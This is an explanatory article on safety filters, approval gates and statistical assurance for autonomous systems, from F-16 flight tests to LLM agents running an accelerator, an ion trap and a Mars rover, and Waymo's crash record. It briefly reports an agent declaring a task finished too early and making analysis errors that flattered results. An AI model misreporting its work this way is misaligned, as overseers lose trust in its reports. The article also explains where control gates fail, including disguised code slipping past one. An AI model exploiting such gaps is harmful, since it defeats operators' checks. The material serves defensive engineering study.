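A cautious designer could set a to 2 m/s² all year. The filter would then require braking from 45 m even on dry roads, and people who depend on the vehicle might want to switch the filter off. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same conflict when they ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions.

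### Trying to break the limits of an F-16

Singletary and colleagues tested a filter of this family, called Guardrails, on the X-62A in September 2024. A human pilot flew, not an AI agent, and had instructions to try to break the limits. The backup was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

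The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the margin and β is a constant. λ is almost zero far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it rises to 1 at the edge of the recoverable region, where the backup has full control. Most barrier-function filters instead solve a small optimisation problem at every instant, which becomes slow for a model with as many variables as an aircraft's.

Over five flights, the pilot tried to breach an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the edge of a permitted area and load limits of 0.2 and 4g, sometimes several at once. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. The jet stayed within the altitude and area limits, but the measured load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Giving the backup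 more control would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some.

These are good results for what seems to be the first such filter flown on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft, though Singletary also heads a company that develops safety software for robots. The filter's proof doesn't depend on who issues the commands, so a hostile human is a reasonable stand-in for a faulty agent, but an agent could find combinations of commands that no test pilot would think to try.

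### What the proofs assume

The small overshoots in g had the same cause as the crash on ice. Guardrails assumed that the jet's load would settle smoothly towards the commanded value, but the real control surfaces behave in a more complicated way. The model also left out wind and changes in airspeed. Simple models are normal in control engineering, and an extra margin would have covered this error. But somebody has to choose that margin, and the proof can't show that it is large enough for conditions the model leaves out.

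Proofs of this kind also assume that the sensor readings are correct. If the braking vehicle is 9 m from the wall but its sensor reads 14 m, it can't stop in time, yet the filter still calculates a comfortable margin. The Michigan F-16 had an older function that used a radar altimeter under the fuselage to warn of approaching ground. In the extreme attitudes of the dive, the altimeter was outside its working range, so the pilot would have received no such warning. The jet didn't have Auto GCAS, and it isn't certain that the system would have saved the pilot. Auto GCAS relies on GPS, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it. The jet had lost its satellite signals, and the pilot had been realigning the other navigation system in flight. Without a trustworthy position, "do no harm" might have required the system not to intervene.

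The backup must also have a safe state it can reach. Stopping short of a wall is safe unless the vehicle stops on a railway crossing. An aircraft has to keep moving, so Guardrails treats a completed turn away from the boundary as safe. This assumes that the airspace behind is empty and that the aircraft has enough fuel to keep flying. Limits can also conflict. A 4g cap protects the pilot, but in the Michigan figures it can nearly double the height needed to pull out of a dive. Combining two limits may therefore leave a much smaller recoverable region than either limit alone.

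Finally, engineers have to be able to write the hazard as a formula. That is easy for an altitude floor or a distance to a wall. During some of the Guardrails tests, the jet lost speed rapidly and the filter did not respond because none of its formulas included speed. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and angle of attack. Some of the worst mistakes an armed aircraft could make, such as attacking the wrong target, cannot be prevented this way because nobody can express "wrong target" in terms of position, speed and load.

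### Filters for neural networks and language models

Published work has tested filters on learned pilots mostly in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew an X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter had to produce the evasive manoeuvre. The filter's designers developed it on a simple model of the aircraft but ran the simulation on a more detailed one identified from flight-test data. This is a useful check on the assumption that the filter's model is correct, although the detailed model also leaves things out.

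Language models are too slow for such work. If one takes two seconds to answer, a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 20 m in the meantime, twice its stopping distance on a dry road. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, recommend using the model as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes it sets a target or another parameter, while a fast conventional controller moves the equipment and a filter checks the result. If the model fails to answer, the controller keeps the last value. (Where a task allows enough time, engineers can also check a whole sequence of commands before any of it runs.)

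Du and Chan treat a hallucination as a disturbance, an error δ added to the model's ideal output. The error changes the controller's command by at most L × |δ|, where L measures how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose a language model chooses a vehicle's target speed, and the controller changes the acceleration by 0.5 m/s² for each metre per second of difference between the target and actual speed. A target that is wrong by 6 m/s then shifts the acceleration by at most 3 m/s². The vehicle stays under control if the inner loop is stable against disturbances of that size.

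But this requires a limit on δ, and language models have no built-in limit. Du and Chan assume only that large errors are improbable, and they call their stability result a design template, not a theorem. Among the systems they survey, the more capable ones often have weaker formal assurance, and they name the widespread lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem. When the output is a single number, such as a target speed, a fixed rule that rejects anything outside 0 to 15 m/s limits the error whatever the model outputs. A target within that range can still be unsafe, since 15 m/s is too fast outside a school.

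Du and Chan include the constraints themselves among the things a language model might adjust. A model that reads the weather report could usefully lower the assumed braking limit from 5 to 2 m/s² before the road freezes, but if it can also raise the limit to 8, a single error can void the filter's guarantee. The filter should therefore reject any value above the one engineers have verified, much as a plant agent may be allowed to request a shutdown but not block one.

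## Language models that write commands for an accelerator, an ion trap and a Mars rover

A language model is too slow to fly a jet, but much other equipment can wait minutes or hours for its next instructions, which leaves time to check the model's commands before they are carried out. At a particle accelerator in California, a human operator approves the commands. At an ion trap in North Carolina, a program approves most of them. For a rover on Mars, engineers ran the model's route through a simulation and edited it before sending it.

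### From a request to an experiment at the Advanced Light Source

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) in Berkeley keeps a beam of electrons circulating in a ring and supplies the light they emit to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has more than 230,000 process variables, which are named values such as a magnet's current or a motor's position. Losing the beam typically means losing at least half an hour, and dozens of experiments may be running at the time.

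Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, describe the Accelerator Assistant, which turns a written request into an experiment on this ring. In their main example, a user wanted to test the insertion devices, rows of magnets with an adjustable gap that make the passing electrons emit light. The user asked the assistant to find each device's widest and narrowest gap over the previous three days, move the device from one to the other and back, and measure the height of the beam along the way. The assistant handles such a request in these steps:

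1. The software condenses the request into a short task description and selects the tools that apply to it.
2. A language model writes a complete plan, including which earlier results each step needs. Operators can inspect the plan at this point.
3. A small, fast model converts "last three days" into exact dates.
4. An agent matches phrases such as "beam size" to process variables by searching a database of about 10,000 important ones.
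5. The software retrieves the old gap readings, and the model writes a script that finds each device's range.
6. The model writes a second script to move the devices and take the measurements. A program analyses the code, and an operator must approve it before it can change anything on the machine.
7. A third script plots the results.

In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc (2025) explain why the underlying framework, also called Osprey, writes the whole plan before acting. Many agents instead choose each action after seeing the result of the last one. Such an agent can lose track of its goal or build on an early mistake, and a person has few natural points to step in before it does something harmful. With a full plan, an operator can approve, edit or reject a step before it runs.

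Osprey makes this approval optional, and users can change the approval settings with typed commands while it runs. The ALS configured its copy to require approval for every write to the control system, so it matters who may change that setting. One approval also covers a whole script. This script changed the gaps dozens of times over about an hour, so the operator has to read the code properly.

The control system provides a second check. The ALS uses EPICS, a software toolkit common at accelerators, and Hellert and colleagues report that EPICS applies the same safety limits to the assistant as to a human operator. Newer versions of Osprey also let a facility set a permitted range for each variable and list the variables that the agent may or may not write.

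Preparing the experiment took a few minutes, while an expert would usually spend several hours writing and debugging scripts. Hellert and colleagues call this a speedup of two orders of magnitude, but it applies only to the preparation. If scripting takes an expert four hours and the measurement takes one, the whole job becomes about five times faster.

The figure of several hours is an estimate of the usual effort rather than a measurement from a timed comparison. Hellert and colleagues do not report how many requests the assistant attempted, how many plans operators changed or rejected, how many scripts failed, or whether a limit ever blocked a command. In the experiment, the beam's height did not depend on whether the gap was opening or closing, as expected. One success at a working accelerator shows that the method is feasible but gives almost no information about how often it fails.

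### An authorization gate for an ion trap

An operator can reasonably read one script for an hour-long experiment, but would soon tire of reviewing programs that an agent writes and revises all day. In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) at Duke University therefore automated most of the approvals. They connected an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to an ion trap, which holds charged atoms in place with electric fields. The agent writes its own control programs, which set laser frequencies, voltages and precisely timed pulses.

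No program reaches the hardware without a token, which is a permission tied to the exact contents of one call. A gate between the agent and the hardware issues most tokens automatically. It first rejects code that contains any construction on a forbidden list. It then runs the program on simulated hardware, records every operation, and compares each frequency, amplitude and voltage with the limits that operators have set for that device. If any value is outside its limit, the gate blocks the program. If the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the program and refers it to a person.

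The gate therefore checks what a program would make the hardware do, however the agent has written it. Suppose the voltage limit is 4 V and a program starts at zero and adds 0.1 V fifty times. No voltage written in the code exceeds 0.1 V, but the simulation reaches 4.1 V on the 41st addition, so the gate blocks the program.

Comparing the recorded values with the limits is a deterministic control that uses no language model. The simulator that supplies those values is much larger than the comparison code and harder to verify. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't reproduce every advanced feature of the device drivers, so the real hardware may behave differently.

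Only a few actions need a person's approval. One is switching off the field that confines the ions, because the trap then loses them and someone has to reload it. Calls to a separate waveform generator also need approval, because the simulator doesn't cover that instrument, though one approval can allow repeated use. The team kept the most hazardous equipment out of the agent's control. The gate rejects any program that operates the valve admitting oxygen to the vacuum chamber, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies atoms.

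The simulation also can't cover programs that react to their own measurements. The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero, so if a program raises the laser power only when it detects light, the simulation never reaches that instruction. Testing every path quickly becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no measurements allow about a million paths. The gate rejects such programs when it recognises them. The calibrations in the study didn't need programs like these, but many useful experiments would.

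The gate approved all 631 realistic calibration programs in a test set. If those programs are representative, the true rate of false rejections is probably below half a per cent. When Wang and colleagues attacked the gate, it blocked every ordinary command beyond a configured limit but let some disguised code through. They designed it for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that is trying to evade it, and they now propose replacing its list of forbidden constructions with a list of permitted ones. They state in one place that the gate blocks any program using a device for which operators have set no limits, and in another that it lets commands to such a device pass. Anyone copying the design would first need to test which of these it does.

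The agent needed little help with routine work. It built five calibration stages from short prompts, and the operator advised on only one, asking for better data and a faster cooling sequence.

A harder task was to cancel magnetic noise from the mains supply, which disturbed the ion's quantum state. The agent needed repeated guidance to extend how long the state survived from about 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds. It kept adjusting the same two settings after this had stopped helping, and it declared the job finished too early. The operator also caught errors in the data analysis that would have made the result look better than it was. The same model solved the individual problems when the team later gave them to it in fresh conversations. Wang and colleagues suspect that a long history of work on one approach makes the model persist with it, though their evidence comes from a single campaign. The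 gate could not have caught any of these mistakes, because all the commands were within their limits.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude planned two drives for Perseverance, a car-sized rover run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December (JPL, *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, 2026).

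Nobody could have supervised these drives live. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, from Anthropic, gives the distance from Earth as 362 million kilometres, which a radio signal takes about 20 minutes to cross. An engineer would see a hazard in a picture from the rover 20 minutes late, and a command to stop would take another 20 minutes to arrive. The second drive took two and a half hours at an average of 1.6 metres a minute, so the rover would have travelled about 65 metres in those 40 minutes. People therefore have to approve a drive before it starts, and anything that must react during the drive has to be on the rover.

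Human planners normally set waypoints for the rover, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where it starts new instructions. For these drives, Claude chose the waypoints using orbital photographs and slope data. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them to Mars.

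JPL states that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that engineers made minor changes when they reviewed it. The engineers also had pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not used. These showed more clearly where sand ripples bordered a narrow stretch of the route, and the engineers divided the route more finely there. Sand is a serious hazard. An earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. A simulation can't detect sand that is missing from its terrain data, so the reviewers contributed new information as well as a second opinion.

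Between waypoints, the rover's own AutoNav system steers around obstacles. It relies on what is visible from the rover and can't plan far ahead, while the orbital images Claude used covered the whole route in less detail. Claude and AutoNav are therefore unlikely to miss the same rock for the same reason. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes an animation of the second drive that helps planners understand why the rover chose one path over another, though they can study it only after the drive.

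Engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. Neither JPL nor Anthropic reports how many changes the reviewers made, how long the review took, or how a human planner's route would have compared. At 95 per cent confidence, two successful drives rule out only failure rates above about 78 per cent, so any trust in the next drive has to come from the checks.

### Language models that respond to faults

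The work on the accelerator, the trap and the rover was planned and could wait for approval. When equipment breaks down, conditions keep changing while the model generates a response.

In *From Detection to Action* (2026), Vyas, Gill and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on faults in simulated mixing tanks and a simulated chemical reactor. Conventional software detects the fault, and the model proposes a recovery plan and the commands to carry it out. A digital twin simulates the result, and a validator based mainly on fixed rules checks it against interlocks and operating limits. If the proposal fails, the software returns the reason to the model and requests another. The reactor tests allowed five retries before a fixed fallback took over.

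| Equipment | Model | Successful fault runs | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 of 50 | 33 s |
| Mixing tanks | GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 50 | 42 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4.1-mini | 28 of 30 | 52 s |
| Reactor | GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 30 | 43 s |

(The published totals for the tanks are 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, but they seem to include ten runs without a fault.)

The hardest fault for GPT-4o-mini was a reactor cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered all ten times, typically after about two retries, while GPT-4o-mini recovered four times out of ten and usually ran out of retries. Vyas and colleagues count a handover to the fallback as a failure because they are measuring the models, but it may be an acceptable outcome for the plant. The dangerous case is a harmful plan that passes the validator. This study provides little evidence of how often that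 happens, because the plant was itself a simulation and a plan that worked in the twin was very likely to work in the plant too.

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes an earlier experiment on real equipment, in which a language model controlled two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. The model took an average of 34 seconds to choose an action, compared with 12 seconds on a digital twin. The twin paused while the model worked, but the real heaters kept running, so each retry started from readings that had changed since the previous attempt. The average temperature error was also about a third larger than with an ordinary PID controller. When the attempts ran out, the software applied the best action it had. That is tolerable for heaters of less than a watt, but at a plant a proposal that has failed its checks should never run.

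In the same study, models had to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation on 180 randomly generated maps of permitted transitions. GPT-4o's first answer was valid 80 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the map, and it always found a valid route within five retries. On the largest maps, a small LLaMA model's first answer was valid only 25 per cent of the time. Retries raised this to just 30 per cent, often because the model proposed the same rejected route again. The validator was useful, but the task didn't need a language model, since a standard search algorithm would find the shortest route every time.

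In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) advise against using a language model where existing rules cover the faults or where a response must come within milliseconds. A model is more useful when recovery depends on manuals, diagrams and fault descriptions that nobody has turned into rules.

The models in these studies are all now well behind the best, and newer ones would probably need fewer retries. But a digital twin can test a plan only against faults its builders have modelled, and a flexible planner would be most valuable for unexpected faults. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, Xia (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from factory automation, where such agents depend on precise digital models and still need people to intervene in safety-critical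 conditions.

### Checking beforehand and monitoring during execution

Software can check a plan very thoroughly before it starts, because it can try out the whole plan and reject it without moving anything. The simplest check covers only the plan's structure, such as whether a valve exists and whether the plant can go directly from one state to the next. This check takes almost no time, but it would accept a target of 60°C for a reactor whose cooling is already at its maximum. A simulation takes longer, but it would show that the reactor can't reach that temperature.

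A check made before an action can go out of date. If the plant is a margin m inside a limit and can drift towards it at a rate of up to r, the check is reliable for at most m/r. For example, if a reactor is 6°C below its limit and can warm by 0.1°C a second, a plan based on that reading is good for 60 seconds. If the model and the validator take 52 seconds, as they did on average in the reactor tests with GPT-4.1-mini, only eight seconds remain to carry it out. An approval should therefore expire, and the software should read the plant again just before it acts.

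Monitoring the real plant during execution can detect a leak or a sticking valve that the simulation left out. By then the plan is already under way, so the monitor needs a safe state it can switch the plant to from every stage, much as the monitors on fighter jets need a recovery manoeuvre.

The length of a run affects how much protection can come from checks beforehand and how much from monitoring during the run. The trap's cooling sequence takes 19 milliseconds, so nearly all the protection against a bad program has to come beforehand. The hour-long sweep at the ALS needs both, because an operator who approves it at the start can't account for a fault that occurs 40 minutes later.

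A third option is to check each command at the moment it would run. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Advanced Photon Source (APS), another large light source near Chicago, does this on some instruments. The server that runs experiments there has a single slot for anything that moves equipment. An agent can read a motor's position at any time, but if it tries to move the motor during a scan, the server rejects the command because the slot is occupied. The server can't detect commands that bypass it, such as when an operator moves the same motor by hand, so Du and colleagues recommend a shared lock as close to the hardware as possible.

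### Permitted commands that do harm

A gate that checks commands against a list of limits blocks a voltage that is too high or a command to a valve that the agent may not touch, but it lets through a permitted command that is wrong for the moment. Opening a feed valve to 30 per cent may be routine on most days but disastrous while a technician has the pipe open. At the ALS, changing an insertion device's gap by a permitted amount could still spoil other people's measurements, because the gap affects the light they receive and the beam as a whole.

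Designers can prevent some of these mistakes by adding conditions to the limits, which turns the limits into interlocks. The feed valve could stay locked shut while the maintenance system lists the pipe as open, as long as technicians keep that list accurate. But designers have to think of each condition, and a command can be wrong for reasons that no sensor measures.

A series of permitted commands can also do harm. Suppose a rule allows an agent to raise a temperature by at most 5°C per command. Twelve commands could then raise it by 60°C. A limit on the temperature itself would prevent this, but other damage can build up while every value stays within its limit. For example, a pump may burn out if it is started 30 times in an hour.

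Wang and colleagues' gate can miss a related problem because it checks the values that each program sets, not values left over from an earlier one. For example, two laser channels might feed the same beam, each limited to 60 per cent of the power that a mirror can withstand. If one program switches on the first channel at full permitted power and leaves it on, and the next does the same with the second, both programs pass but the mirror receives 120 per cent of the power it can withstand. Wang and colleagues leave operators to set limits on combined power, and a gate can enforce such a limit only if it tracks what is already on.

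Checking every sequence in advance is impossible, since 20 permitted commands can form about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Setting a rule about the state of the equipment takes much less work. The rule "total power on the mirror must stay below 100 per cent" covers every sequence that could push the power to that limit, as long as the system measures or calculates the total correctly. Rules about running totals, such as pump starts per hour, can limit wear in the same way.

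Designers can also give the agent fewer ways to combine commands. Du and colleagues recommend offering one tool that takes an image at a given place, instead of separate tools for moving the motors, opening the shutter and reading the detector. Code that engineers have tested then sets the order of the steps. The agent loses some of the freedom that let the Duke agent build its own experiments. An operator could reasonably allow that freedom when the worst outcome is a lost ion, but refuse it when someone could be injured.

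Repeating a command can also cause harm. If an agent requests a dose of reagent and receives no reply, it may request another even though the first has already been added. Du and colleagues point out that an unanswered request may still have been accepted, so the software should check what happened before resending it.

### Places without existing machine protection

Large accelerators had strong protection long before anyone connected a language model to them. In *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators*, Sulc, Hellert and colleagues (2024) proposed that the existing systems for protecting equipment and people should stay independent of any AI, and that agents should begin by monitoring and making suggestions. Du and colleagues take the same position at the APS. They treat the agent as a fallible operator that the existing machine protection and the human operators can always overrule.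 This is consistent with the official advice against letting language models make safety decisions, because other equipment still makes those decisions.

A small workshop, a farm or a start-up's laboratory may have no such machine protection. If an agent issues one harmful command in every 1,000 and its gate misses one in ten of those, then one command in 10,000 does damage at a site without machine protection. With the same agent and gate, the rate falls to one in a million at a facility whose machine protection fails one time in 100 when it is needed. An accident-free record at an accelerator would therefore be poor evidence that the agent and gate are safe in a workshop, and the ALS has not published such a record.

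The methods apply to other settings better than the results do. A workshop can require a full plan before anything moves, tie each approval to the exact command, and withhold its most dangerous equipment from the agent. Simulation is harder to copy, because the Duke gate relies on a simulator built for one family of control hardware and JPL's digital twin belongs to a mission whose engineers use it every day. A gate without a good simulator can still enforce limits on individual values, but it will detect less of what a program does.

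Du and colleagues recommend putting limits in the tool that the agent calls when an instrument's control software has none of its own. These limits should cover how far and how fast equipment can move, which combinations of states are forbidden, and how often commands can arrive. A separate gateway can let the agent read only a named set of variables and write only to those its task requires, and no change to the agent's code can override it. Du and colleagues also say that instructions in a prompt are not an enforceable boundary, because the model may misinterpret them.

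Where people could be near the equipment, the owner also needs protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a guard or an emergency stop that cuts the power. Some instrument software relies on the connecting agent program to ask for human approval. The APS tool server that Du and colleagues describe moves equipment as soon as it receives a valid call, so a laboratory that installed it without an approval step elsewhere would have no human check.

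## Waymo: assurance from miles driven

The chemical plant and the accelerators needed less evidence about the learned agent because verified equipment around it could deal with many of its mistakes. City traffic has no equivalent of a relief valve, since a car that brakes hard to avoid one collision can cause another. But Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a very long record of its agent at work, which the other operators lack. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

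### The argument for trusting a record

A record on public roads reflects whatever hazards the cars met there, including those a proof would miss because engineers did not think of them or could not express them as a formula. People already judge human drivers by their records. A driving test lasts under an hour, nobody can verify a driver's brain, and insurers set premiums largely by the driver's record since the test.

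Waiting for proof also carries risk. On Waymo's figures, human drivers covering the same miles would have had 841 more injury crashes. No one has yet proved the cars' neural networks safe, so a regulator who required that proof would still be keeping them off the road. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that modelled deploying driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people and holding them back for years until they are much safer. Early deployment prevented more harm in the model.

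### What surrounds the driving software

Waymo's learned software interprets data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this combination of sensors indispensable. According to the company's 2021 safety report, each car also has backup steering and braking, a second computer that can stop the car if the main computer fails, and a separate collision-avoidance system that can brake if the main software misses an obstacle.

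A car that can't continue is supposed to reach a safe state by itself, usually by stopping. Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous, so Waymo's crash figures include cases in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo.

Waymo's cars have no onboard supervisor, but a car in an unusual situation can contact a remote assistant, who gives it information about its surroundings while the software keeps driving. An outside audit found that this programme follows industry best practice. Remote assistance is neither approval nor supervision as earlier sections used those terms, because the software determines when to request help and won't request it if it hasn't detected anything unusual.

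Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations. Waymo then argues in a safety case that this process is adequate. It later checks that argument against the mileage record, which it says isn't meant to establish whether the cars are safe enough. The testing and the safety case have to come first because a mileage record can't justify the first ride.

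### 271 million miles against human drivers

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with that of all human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, using police reports and traffic estimates. It counts every crash, regardless of fault. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too little for a comparison, and gives more weight to the districts where they drive most.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
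|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo concentrates on these outcomes because its minor crashes are hard to compare with those of human drivers. It must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, and in 41 per cent of its reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile an hour. Human drivers seldom call the police about collisions that minor.

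The rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 79 to 85 per cent. The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes, against an expected 58, but even allowing for chance, the reduction would be at least about 85 per cent.

The choice of human benchmark affects the result more than chance does. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes nationally that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody can calculate their crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

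Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but it uses reports that the law requires and publishes the data for others to check. Its researchers have published the method in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark over 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. The reduction was still 96 per cent after 271.3 million miles.

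The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar overall result in a separate study of about 50 million miles, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The results by city are less consistent. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's own analysis of injury crashes found its largest reduction, 90 per cent, in San Francisco. The studies cover different mileage and may count different crashes. Waymo's weighting by district also gives San Francisco a human injury rate nearly three times that of Los Angeles. Both studies found lower overall crash rates for Waymo, but the size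 of the reduction in any one city is much less certain.

Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure, and Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that caused an injury. This is a good answer because empty seats can't lower the number of airbag crashes.

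### Closed lanes in November 2026

Waymo's most serious trouble of 2026 occurred on freeways, which that comparison leaves out. By June, Waymo had identified at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports that the software either missed the closure signs or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled the software and began installing a fix on 16 June, according to the recall notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

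The fix wasn't enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 9 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the closed-lane incidents.

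On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective steps, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways everywhere but continued on city streets.

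On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, which appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the remedy was to stop the cars from using freeways at all. This fixed limit is crude, but it works even if the software still can't recognise a closure. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo can't simply keep its cars away from police officers, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

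### One fault in every car

The 82 per cent figure is compatible with the recalls because it is an average that measures harm, and a fault may exist for a long time without causing any. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November was counted as an injury crash.

Even a fault that injures people can be invisible in the average crash rate. Suppose the software always fails to recognise one arrangement of cones, which the fleet meets once in 10 million miles, and the car drives into the coned-off area, injuring somebody one time in ten. This would add one injury crash per 100 million miles to the 67 that Waymo's cars would have anyway. They would still have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the extra risk would fall almost entirely on road workers, who get little of the benefit.

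A closure that confuses one human driver won't necessarily confuse the next, but every Waymo shares the systematic faults in the company's software. Three cars in one closure on one day fit that pattern. Waymo also disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, that its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off while the bus was still displaying its stop signals. In May 2026 it recalled 3,791 driving systems that could slow for standing water and then drive into it, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026).

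Shared software also makes repairs quicker. Every affected car had the school-bus update by the time Waymo filed its report, whereas no one can correct a bad habit in thousands of human drivers at once. But the June fix shows that a quick repair still needs evidence that it works.

### How much testing a claim needs

Earlier sections used a rule for the most that a clean record can show, and it has a short derivation. If failures happen independently at a steady rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). A high rate would make a clean record unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

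e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

On the hourly scale, SIL 3 requires a rate of less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. To show that a system meets this threshold, n must be about 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years for a single unit. A fleet of 4,488 cars running day and night could accumulate those hours in about nine months.

If Waymo's cars averaged 20 miles an hour, their record to June amounts to about 13.6 million hours, less than half of what demonstrating SIL 3 would require, even with no dangerous failures. At the same speed, human drivers have an injury crash about every 13,000 hours. These crashes aren't equivalent to dangerous failures, since other people cause many of them, but the gap shows that people accept a level of risk from driving that is high enough to measure, which is why mileage can be persuasive on the road.

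Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse. They calculated that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far, and that measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

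Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June, just short of Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 275 million. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they will have passed that figure soon afterwards. But the figure assumes no fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. With one fatal crash, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the fleet needs about 435 million miles to meet the benchmark. With three, it needs about 710 million.

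The national death rate is also an awkward comparison because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. A fall in deaths is likely, given the sharp fall in serious injuries, but it hasn't been measured.

### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, that failures are independent, and that someone notices every failure. Closures break the independence assumption. A thousand cars passing the same correctly marked closure provide much less evidence than a thousand cars each passing a different one.

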